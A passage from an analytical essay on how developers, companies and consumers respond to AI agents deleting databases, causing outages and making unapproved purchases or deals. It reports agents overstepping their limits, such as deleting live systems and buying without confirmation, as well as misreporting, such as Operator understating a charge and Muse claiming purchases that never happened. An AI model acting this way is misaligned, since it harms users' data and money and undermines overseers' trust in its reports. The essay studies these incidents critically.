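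Holding a developer responsible may also not be defensive. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analyzed what four prominent early adopters wrote about their work with agents in 2025, then surveyed a broader group of developers in 2026. It found that accountability was "firmly human" in 2025 and concluded that this was fundamentally still true in 2026, although agents had become much more involved in the work. The study is exploratory and does not claim that its survey represents developers in general. But if developers expect to answer for their own agents' mistakes, many who blamed Crane were applying the rule they would apply to themselves. As agents do more of the work, that rule also makes developers answerable for more that they did not do themselves, which brings them closer to the position Elish describes.

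### Whether "user error" made anyone more careful

Calling a loss user error can prompt other people to take a precaution, but it can also let them conclude that the same thing could not happen to them. Both responses appear in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum. One customer wrote that after reading Crane's post he had added a backup system to his project in addition to Railway's standard one. Another wrote that people "should be fine" as long as they did not keep a production key in a random file "like this guy did".

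The extra backup is a clear example of adaptation by a bystander, because he said what he had changed and why. The other customer's advice is also sound, and he added that tokens with narrower scopes would be nice. But the advice protects only people who search their files. The day before the deletion, Crane would probably have agreed that nobody should leave a production key lying around, but he did not know he had one.

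In a thread on the FreeBSD operating system's forum, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, named after Crane's post, a developer wrote that he could hardly believe the story. He kept his agent in a sandbox and had three remote and three local copies of his work, so he had less to learn from the incident and could reasonably carry on as before. Another member objected that a code repository is different from a large database that handles every transaction, so the developer might be less confident at a business like PocketOS.

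These are only a few people who chose to post. Railway could report how many customers replaced account-wide tokens with narrower ones, and how many set up backups outside the volume, in the month before April 25 and the month after.

Some customers who heard only that Crane got everything back may have overestimated what Railway can restore. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped the contents of a production database asked Railway to recover it as it had recovered PocketOS's. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume and this was a command run inside the database. Railway advises customers with production databases to combine volume backups, continuous backups and exported copies they control.

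Railway's own agent may also be prone to this kind of failure. Abdelwahab says it holds every destructive operation for the user to review. But another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent, when asked to analyze a connection error, deleted the database and the disk with the data. The claim rests on that one post, and nobody from Railway answered in the thread.

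### Similar losses in 2026

Similar cases came before and after PocketOS in 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the free data-course provider DataTalks.Club, described losing its course platform early in the year. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, covers a developer whose database Claude Opus 5 erased in July. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a mass deletion of files in September.

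| Date | Reported loss | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Claude Code destroyed DataTalks.Club's course platform and its database; Amazon's cloud service later restored the data | Grigorev's |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 reset all 22 tables of a personal web project; most of the data was recoverable | One developer's Reddit post, reported by Antipov |
| September 2026 | Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds | One developer's Reddit post, since deleted, reported by TechRadar |

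In all three cases, the evidence comes from the person who suffered the loss. PocketOS is better documented because Railway confirmed the deletion and explained the recovery. A detailed first-person account may well be true, but a news story that repeats a Reddit post is not independent confirmation.

The July case also shows how a similar loss can happen after a company has fixed the cause of an earlier one. The developer had connected Claude directly to his production database and allowed it to run commands. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this using a scratch database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the production database as the scratch one. Railway's 48-hour delay would not have helped, since the data was with another provider and nobody had deleted a volume. Prisma already refused the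 most destructive commands from agents it detected until a human consented, but this command was nominally a comparison. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma's Madden (2026) calls such losses tool failures and says that it is easy to sneer at the unlucky developer. He was promoting a new version of Prisma, but the July case supports his view.

Losses can increase even if users have learned from earlier ones. If people use agents three times as much and the chance of a loss per session halves, losses still rise by half. News stories can increase even faster once journalists recognize this kind of failure, and many cases seem to go unreported. A commenter on The Daily WTF who said he worked in technical support for a cloud storage company called the number of emails from customers who had lost everything, including backups, "astonishing". The victims in the table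 are also different people. Repeated losses would be evidence of normalization if the later victims had read about the earlier ones and left the same weakness in place. The July developer had given his agent direct access to production, but he also had backups, and it is not known whether he had heard of PocketOS.

Grigorev, who blamed himself for the loss, did reduce his agent's autonomy. By his account, he had relied too much on Claude Code to run the commands that build and destroy his infrastructure. Afterward he stopped letting it run them, reviewed each planned change himself and turned on deletion protection to guard against the same failure. The loss deterred him from delegating one kind of task.

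## Amazon's outages and company surveys: what organizations do after an incident

Grigorev could stop delegating a risky task as soon as he decided to. In a large company, engineers use the agent, managers set targets for its use and press officers explain its failures, and each group can respond differently to the same failure. Amazon is the best-documented example. After an agent disrupted one of its services, the company denied that AI was to blame but tightened its controls anyway.

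### Kiro and the thirteen-hour outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use to see what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was interrupted for 13 hours.

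Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but the ones involved here did not. A senior employee said AI tools had caused at least two outages in recent months, after engineers let the tools resolve a problem without intervention. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant.

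Amazon told the Financial Times that both cases were user error and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. It said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected". In a rebuttal posted on its own site around February 20 (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*), Amazon said the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also rejects the word "outage", although the Financial Times reports that the company's internal review of the December incident used it.

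The two sides disagree more about what to call the cause of the December incident than about what happened. Amazon described it as an access control issue, "not an AI autonomy issue". In practice the two mostly overlap, because an agent with overly broad permissions and no second approver has too much autonomy. Amazon may have meant that Kiro never exceeded its permissions, which seems to be true. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting a live system to repair it.

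### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours on March 5, 2026. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details, and the outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous software deployment. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week.

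The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, examined the problem at a weekly operations meeting. He asked staff to attend, though the meeting was normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for the meeting, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards.

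In its second rebuttal, which Quinn dates to March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is accurate, the failure had little to do with autonomy, because a person acted on the tool's advice. A permission prompt would not have helped, but a second engineer who knew the wiki was outdated might have caught the mistake.

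Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) credits the Financial Times with discovering this, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits CNBC. The deletion looks bad for a company that sells AI coding tools, but it may have corrected an error. Job cuts were also a suspected cause of the outages. Engineers had told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of the cuts, a claim Amazon disputes.

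Accounts conflict about what Amazon changed after these outages. The Financial Times reports that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to The HR Digest, CNBC quoted Treadwell promising temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site.

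Treadwell's phrase covers all changes, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Amazon could therefore have slowed down every change to its checkout system and still have been right that it had no new rule for AI users. That would not explain the reported sign-off requirement for junior engineers, unless Amazon dropped or never adopted it. Amazon confirms that it updated its internal guidance. It probably also slowed down some critical changes, but it is still unclear whether AI-assisted changes ever needed senior approval.

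### Denying the cause and adding the control

The response to the December outage is clearer because Amazon has described it. AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training and other safeguards it has not specified. Employees had told the Financial Times that one engineer and an agent could change a live system without anyone else's approval, and these measures addressed that weakness.

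Peer review counts as deterrence if a colleague has to approve each change before Kiro makes it, because the agent then has less autonomy in production than it had in December. It is closer to adaptation if the colleague approves an engineer's access once and Kiro can then do whatever that access allows, because the agent keeps about as much autonomy as before. Amazon has not said which it chose, but either one goes further than blaming the engineer and changing nothing.

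Publicity probably had little to do with Amazon's response. Amazon told the Financial Times about the new safeguards before the newspaper published its first article on the outage, so that article cannot have prompted them. The plans for the retail site also came from an internal meeting, although by then Amazon had spent weeks arguing in public about Kiro. The case is therefore better evidence of how organizations respond to their own failures than of how they respond to reading about someone else's.

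Amazon had good commercial reasons to deny that autonomy was at fault. AWS, which earns 60% of Amazon's operating profit, sells Kiro to other companies and could have lost customers by saying that the agent had made a bad decision. Its engineers had different incentives, since they would have to deal with the next outage. Amazon says its internal error reviews cover even incidents that customers barely notice. The fix in this case is also much the same whether the problem was the engineer's permissions or the agent's freedom, since either way a second person should check before anyone deletes a live system.

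So a company's use of the phrase "user error" is poor evidence of normalization, just as it was poor evidence of what individual developers did after PocketOS. A review rule is also weak evidence of careful review. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If the second reviewer does the same, Amazon has added an approval step without much scrutiny, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from human sign-off in general. The number of changes reviewers reject would help settle this.

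### Amazon went on promoting AI coding tools

Neither set of outages led Amazon to use AI less. Before the Financial Times' February article, the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it was tracking their progress. A November 2025 memo had pushed staff toward Kiro and away from competing tools. About half a year later, according to Tangermann in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, Amazon also gave employees Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which they had been asking for. Amazon said at the time that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro.

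Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, cites Financial Times reporting that by May 2026 Amazon had an internal leaderboard of AI use, and employees were running its AI tool on trivial tasks to improve their rank. Amazon told staff that their scores would not affect performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

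Amazon later shut the leaderboard down. It told employees that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several of them told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. According to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Treadwell told staff that the company had created the leaderboard with "good intentions". In October, Terkowitz announced a revised guideline for software engineers that puts outcomes above the choice of tools, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* (Moore, 2026) presents this as a warning against using AI for its own sake.

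The reported reasons for this retreat concern waste, cheating and results for customers, not outages, so it is not evidence of deterrence. The leaderboard also measured how much people used AI, not how much they let it do. An engineer could have climbed the ranking by asking Kiro pointless questions, without giving it any power over a live system. Ending the contest may still have made engineers a little more careful, because they had more time to check what AI produced once they were no longer competing to use more of it.

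Amazon also kept building agents. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team called Velocity Labs that took an open-source AI model from concept to release in less than a week. Wheatley (2026) reports in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* that AWS used its re:Invent conference on November 30 to announce self-learning agents and mathematical tools for finding bugs. The bug-finding tools suggest that Amazon wants more automated checking along with more automated coding. In March, Treadwell had already promised safeguards that would include fixed rules and agents.

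### What company surveys asked, and who paid for them

Amazon is unusual because it sells the agent that failed and employs thousands of people who can review the agent's work. Surveys cover many more firms, but in much less detail. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, published two in April 2026, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) and *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* summarizes another, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) produced in August. *But is that real work?* (Kulp, 2025) covers an earlier survey by Harvard Business Review and the software company Workato. The consultancy Deloitte also asked about agents in a survey published in January 2026.

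| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 15, 2026 | Zenity, which sells agent security | Organizations; no number in the summary | Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% "occasionally or sometimes" |
| Same survey | Same | Same | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 20, 2026 | Token Security, which sells security for machine accounts | Organizations; no number in the summary | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
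| EMA, August 2026, in SecurityInfoWatch | Cequence Security, a security company | Enterprises; no number in the summary | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Harvard Business Review, 2025, in Kulp | Workato, which sells integration and automation software | More than 600 technology leaders | Full trust in agents for core processes | 6% |
| Same survey | Same | Same | Plans to invest more in agents over two years | 86% |
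| Deloitte, January 2026 | Deloitte, which sells consulting | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | A mature system for governing agents | 21% |

The percentage of organizations reporting incidents depends a great deal on what each survey counted. The Alliance's two surveys came out five days apart, yet one found incidents at 47% of organizations and the other at 65%. The first covered security incidents and the second covered agent-related incidents, a broader category, and the samples may also have differed. EMA also found 65%, but only about 29% of its respondents reported measurable harm. The other 36% had near misses, in which someone caught the agent before it did any damage.

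Zenity, Token Security and Cequence all benefit if companies believe that agents often misbehave. Workato, as Kulp points out, benefits instead from presenting its way of coordinating agents as the answer to companies' doubts about them. Each sponsor therefore has a reason to choose questions and headlines that help sell its product, though this doesn't make the results false. It still seems safe to conclude that many companies have seen an agent do something it was not supposed to do.

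### No survey follows the same firms over time

None of the five surveys reports what the same firms did before and after an incident. The Alliance's April 20 summary comes closest, stating that organizations are prioritizing risk management (29%), monitoring (28%) and permission control (19%) "as a result" of incidents. This causal claim goes beyond the evidence, since a single survey cannot show what these firms would have prioritized without the incidents. If the claim is correct, it suggests that firms adapted more than they were deterred, because monitoring an agent does not by itself reduce what the agent is allowed to do.

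Comparing firms that had an incident with firms that did not would also be misleading. Suppose a survey covers 100 large firms with many agents and 100 small firms with few. Among the large firms, 80% have had an incident, and 70% review their agents' permissions. Among the small firms, 20% have had an incident, and 30% review permissions. Within each group, firms are equally likely to review permissions whether or not they had an incident. In the combined results, however, 62% of the firms with an incident review permissions, against 38% of the others. The incidents would seem to have made firms more careful, although in this example they had no effect.

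A better survey would follow a group of firms over time and compare those that had an incident with similar firms that did not. Security companies may already have the necessary records, because their software tracks what their customers' agents can access.

### Agents withdrawn or restricted

The most direct figure on withdrawals comes from EMA, which found that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. SecurityInfoWatch gives no breakdown of the reasons. A company might end a pilot because the agent seemed too risky, was expensive or did not work well. The last explanation is plausible, since agents fell short of expectations on every measure in the Workato survey, including productivity and revenue.

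An agent can also keep its access after a company stops the pilot. EMA found that companies had given many abandoned pilots production access and credentials and had not fully cleaned up afterward. In the Alliance's April 20 survey, only 21% of organizations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. PocketOS lost its database through a token created for an unrelated purpose, and an abandoned pilot can leave similar tokens behind.

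Organizations restrict agents much more often than they withdraw them. In the April 20 survey, 53% of organizations let agents act autonomously on low-risk tasks and had people review higher-risk ones, while only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. In the Workato survey, 43% of technology leaders trusted agents only with routine tasks, 39% limited them to supervised or noncore work, and 8% did not trust them with business operations at all.

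But these figures show how cautious companies are, not whether they have become more cautious. A firm that has never let an agent make payments was not deterred by a recent failure. The Workato survey appeared in December 2025, before the press reported the Kiro outage and months before PocketOS lost its data, so neither story could have affected its results. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database earlier, but the published findings do not cover what shaped respondents' views.

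The restrictions may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they gave agents the minimum access required for their work. About 34% checked an agent's authorization when it tried to act. The rest mostly relied on standing permissions or periodic reviews, so an agent could use an old permission for something nobody intended when granting it. Nearly 55% needed hours and manual steps to detect and contain an agent that had gone beyond its scope, which is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

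Employees can also get around restrictions without meaning any harm. In the April 20 survey, 82% of organizations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. An employer that bars agents from accessing customer data after an incident restricts the agents it knows about, but the others may continue as before. Surveys of security managers will tend to miss this, because managers can only report the agents they have found.

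### Why spending can rise while permissions narrow

In the Workato survey, 86% of technology leaders said their companies planned to invest more in agents, and only 6% fully trusted agents with core processes. Both can be true because investment mostly reflects how many agents a company runs and how much work it gives them, while permissions determine what each agent can do. For example, a company might have ten coding agents that can all change its production database. If one of them deleted a table, the company might remove production access from eight of them and then buy 90 more agents to answer questions at its IT help desk. The number of agents that could repeat the deletion would fall from ten to two, even though the company would have ten times as many agents.

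EMA's figures are consistent with this kind of growth. Nearly 46% of respondents were expanding their use of agents across several departments. The most common use was the IT help or service desk, at 56.4%, followed by software development at 37.6%. A help desk agent can still do damage, for instance by resetting the wrong person's password, but a company can usually limit it to a few actions. Workato's chief information officer, Carter Busse, told Kulp that many current agents perform simple tasks such as creating support tickets, and that widespread use of complex agents might be two or three years away.

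Some of the money may pay for the restrictions. A company that buys software to monitor its agents, or assigns engineers to review their changes, spends more on agents because it trusts them less. Competition can also keep spending high after a failure. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant commenting on Amazon's outages, told Rogelberg that "everybody is going to deploy AI" and that he objected only to using it for its own sake or too hastily. A company that shares his view will look for safer ways to use agents and rarely consider giving them up.

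Amazon's planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $131 billion the year before, is even less informative about caution. Much of it pays for computing capacity that AWS rents to customers, and Amazon would spend that money whether or not Kiro needed approval to delete a live system.

But rising investment is equally compatible with normalization. The company in the example could have bought its 90 new agents and left all ten coding agents with access to production. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to compare how many agents could change a live system without approval just before the incident and a few months later. Amazon could make this comparison for Kiro from its own access records.

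## Unapproved purchases and sales by AI agents

People who let an AI agent shop or sell for them at home usually have only the permission prompt as a safeguard, while Amazon can require a second engineer to check an agent's planned actions. In two well-documented cases, the agent went ahead without a prompt, once because the product failed to show one and once because the user had told the agent it didn't need to ask.

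### Operator and the $31.43 eggs

In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search them, but he didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

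Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43. It reported the purchase only afterward, and gave the total as $19.68.

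Fowler had authorized Operator to search and, at most, fill a cart, but his logins also let it pay. OpenAI said that, as a safeguard, Operator had to get the user's confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company admitted to Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so his case was probably not the only one. OpenAI said it had begun to make the confirmation requirements stricter and to get better at detecting ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask.

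If OpenAI made the fix it described, this was adaptation, since Operator could still buy things. OpenAI didn't tell Fowler how often Operator had failed to ask for confirmation, so it is hard to judge whether the fix worked. OpenAI also didn't blame him, perhaps because Operator had plainly broken the company's own rule.

Fowler's response is harder to classify. His column mentions neither a refund nor any change in what he let Operator do, and he wrote it too soon afterward to show any lasting change in his habits. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* relies on this column alone. The case is still fairly well documented, with a named buyer, an itemized charge and an admission of error from the company.

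### Muse and the keyboard

In September 2026, Meta announced Muse, a personal agent that can browse, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta promised Muse would need approval before sensitive actions such as sending email or completing a purchase, users would set its access separately for each app, and they could see a record of everything it had done. Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse answer people interested in a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace.

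Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and arranged for him to collect the keyboard from Robb's building that evening. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Robb learned of the deal only after the buyer had left at 9:38 and given him a negative rating.

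The first news reports did not establish what Robb had allowed Muse to do. On September 28, the headline of TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* included his claim that Muse had given out his address without permission. The same day, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Robb then reviewed Muse's activity with Meta and found that he had authorized more than he meant to. Muse had offered him one-time or permanent permission to send Marketplace messages, and he had chosen "Allow Always". According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), that permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address that he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

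Robb's misunderstanding seems reasonable. Meta's promised checks covered purchases and email, but Robb was selling, and Muse sent the deal as a Marketplace message. Muse's permission covered all messages in that channel, regardless of what they committed him to. Robb was thinking about consequences, so he saw answering "is this still available?" as different from inviting a stranger to his building. Users of coding agents can make a similar mistake when they permanently approve a whole type of command.

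Robb's screenshots show the keyboard listed at 15 Canadian dollars, but Mint reports that Muse accepted a $600 offer for it. The screenshots are better evidence, and Robb probably wouldn't have complained of a "lowball price" if someone had offered him $600 for a $15 keyboard. The larger figure may come from a price display error, which Mint also mentions, or from a different item. Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian retelling of an Associated Press report, describes a separate case in which Muse proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error Meta admitted.

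Meta was less willing to admit fault over the pickup. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first replied that in similar reports Muse had usually been following direct instructions, according to *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. After the review, he said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Yet Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. Amazon responded similarly to its December outage.

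A clearer prompt is a weaker fix than Amazon's peer review, though. It may lead some people to choose one-time permission, but anyone who still chooses "always" is as exposed as Robb was. Requiring Muse to get separate approval before it shares an address or agrees to a meeting would protect them too.

Robb changed more than Meta did. He first told Muse in the chat never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse replied that it would comply. Like Lemkin's code freeze, that safeguard works only if the agent follows a typed instruction. Later, according to Mediafax, Robb considerably restricted Muse's access to his apps. This is a clearer case of deterrence than anything Lemkin did inside Replit. However, Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, warns in the same report that withdrawing a permission does not automatically delete what the agent has already read.

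### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

A larger loss occurred in a trial that The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025, in which an Anthropic agent called Claudius ran a kiosk for the newspaper's staff. Claudius lost more than $1,000 within three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. It gave away nearly all its stock and bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes". Journalists talked it into setting every price to zero. While a second agent, Seymour Cash, was supervising Claudius, the journalists faked a board resolution, which both agents accepted.

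The loss was more than 30 times Fowler's, but it is much weaker evidence about whether failures make users more cautious. Claudius's job was to run the kiosk, so its purchases, though foolish, were not unapproved in the way Fowler's eggs were. The staff were also trying to make it fail. Journalists who got free snacks from it lost nothing that might make them more careful with their own agents.

Anthropic's response at its own kiosk is more informative. The company, a vendor that had set out to find faults, adapted by updating the software and tightening its controls. The kiosk began to make a profit, though its agents still fell for an illegal trade in onion futures. Anthropic concluded that such agents need strict guardrails.

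The trial also tested deliberate attempts to trick an agent. As far as Fowler's and Robb's accounts show, nobody was trying to trick Operator or Muse. An agent that buys and sells among strangers will meet people who gain from its mistakes, and a user who has seen only accidental errors may underestimate how much the agent could lose.

### Stories without a receipt

In some viral stories, agents spend thousands of dollars on online courses or furniture. These stories should count as unverified until a named buyer, merchant or card issuer confirms a charge. If true, they would be more important than the egg purchase, because they would test whether large losses make people more careful.

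A screenshot of an agent announcing a purchase does not prove that the purchase happened as described. Operator misstated the price of its own purchase by almost $12. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Muse has told people about purchases that never happened. The article summarizes a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. A Meta spokesman called the examples isolated and said that many of the problems were hallucinations, in which the model made things up, and that the company had fixed this. Someone could therefore honestly post that their agent bought a $3,000 sofa when it had not, and a card statement would show whether they had been charged.

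Untraceable stories also can't be counted. Five posts about furniture might describe five losses, the same loss, or no real loss. These stories also tend to lack the details needed to tell deterrence from normalization, such as whether the user had approved purchases in advance, got the money back or removed the card afterward. Even in Robb's case, which has a named seller, one news report gave a price 40 times the listed one, and the error could be corrected only because there were screenshots.

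But a false story can still frighten people who believe it, so even an invented story about a sofa could deter them from using AI agents. If they later learn that it was invented, they may start to doubt true reports as well.

The documented cases are biased toward reviewers. Fowler and Robb both review technology for an audience, so they had reason to try new agents early and publish what went wrong. An ordinary customer who loses $31 will probably ask for a refund and tell a few friends. Reviewers may also keep testing agents because it is their job, or drop them more readily because the test is over.

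### Who bears the loss

Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, told the personal finance publication Kiplinger that when a customer authorizes an AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility." The comparison is to lending someone a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorized because the cardholder handed over the card. This is one executive's description, not a legal ruling, and his company would benefit if shops and banks verified people more often. But it explains why a customer could lose a dispute even when the agent ignored an instruction.

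*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) illustrates how an unapproved purchase can happen. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of a charge, and the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate. The retailer checked only that the agent held a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the limit on this task never left the agent company's system.

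Fowler's purchase fits this description closely. Instacart could see his login and saved card, but his request, which was only to find eggs, was in Operator's chat. OpenAI's admission would have helped him in a dispute. A customer whose vendor had found "no breach" would be in a worse position.

Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by an AI. It does not explain the terms. The policy might cover only certain agents, or it might cover a shirt in the wrong size but not a shirt the user never wanted. According to Kiplinger, customers with other cards can do little after an agent makes an incorrect purchase.

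Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. It had not become law when Luitel wrote about it in late August. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has authorized in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require such agents to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user has delegated authority to an agent.

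Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. He proposes that the agent company sign a statement of each task's limits, and that the retailer check it before accepting an order. An order for the shirt would then fail at checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates some of these records, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. NIST has proposed starting its work on agent identity with agents inside organizations, and may address consumers' agents later.

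Better records would help someone in Fowler's position much more than someone in Robb's, because they would show that Fowler asked for a search and that Robb chose "Allow Always", which counts against him. Robb might still benefit from the bill's requirement that authority be transparent and limited, if a regulator or court decided that a permission did not meet that requirement when the user had misunderstood how much they were allowing.

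### Whether a $31 mistake should teach caution

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year for someone and saves $2 worth of time on each. If one purchase goes wrong and costs $31, the user is still $369 ahead, or $400 ahead with a refund, so it would be sensible to keep using the agent.

The size of the loss from an unapproved purchase is partly luck. Fowler lost only $31.43 because he had asked Operator about eggs, but the incident showed that it could pay with a saved card without asking him. If he had been looking for a laptop, the same failure might have cost $1,500. For users deciding how cautious to be, the amount an agent could have spent is a better guide than the amount lost.

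Users can easily limit that amount without giving up the agent. Kiplinger relays Painter's advice to give agents read-only access, set up a separate account with a small balance for their purchases, and turn on real-time alerts. Fowler found out about the eggs from such an alert. A reader of his column who moved $100 into a separate account and kept letting an agent shop would have adapted, and would probably be better protected than one who stopped using agents for a month.

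Neither case shows whether other users withdrew payment access. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* that Robb's post drew criticism online from people worried about AI systems making decisions independently. According to The Insider, people have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since its launch. But download counts don't show how many users connected a card, and someone alarmed by Robb's story could have removed a card and kept the app. Meta's permission records could distinguish users who kept a card connected from those who removed one or never connected one.

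Losing money also seems a poor predictor of who reacts. Robb lost none and cut Muse's access anyway, probably because a stranger outside his home worried him more than the price of a keyboard. Much of the inconvenience fell on the buyer, who drove for half an hour and waited about 20 minutes, and another seller might have ignored it. The buyer had not chosen to deal with an agent and could not reliably tell from the chat that he was, so Robb suggested labeling such messages "Sent By Muse", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The buyer later returned and bought something else from Robb.

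Refunds similarly give users less reason to become cautious, but they can make whoever pays for them more cautious. A customer may see one wrong purchase in several years, whereas a card issuer that covers such mistakes would see thousands and could refuse to cover purchases by agents that buy without asking.

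## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and the psychology of near misses

Fowler lost $31, Robb lost no money, and many agent errors do no harm. After enough harmless errors, a user may conclude either that the agent is safe or that the next error will do serious harm. Summer Yue's experience in February 2026 is a good test case. She is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend, and she explained publicly why she had trusted the agent.

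### How the agent lost its instruction

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. For weeks she had used it on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. Then she asked it to check her real inbox in the same way and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces.

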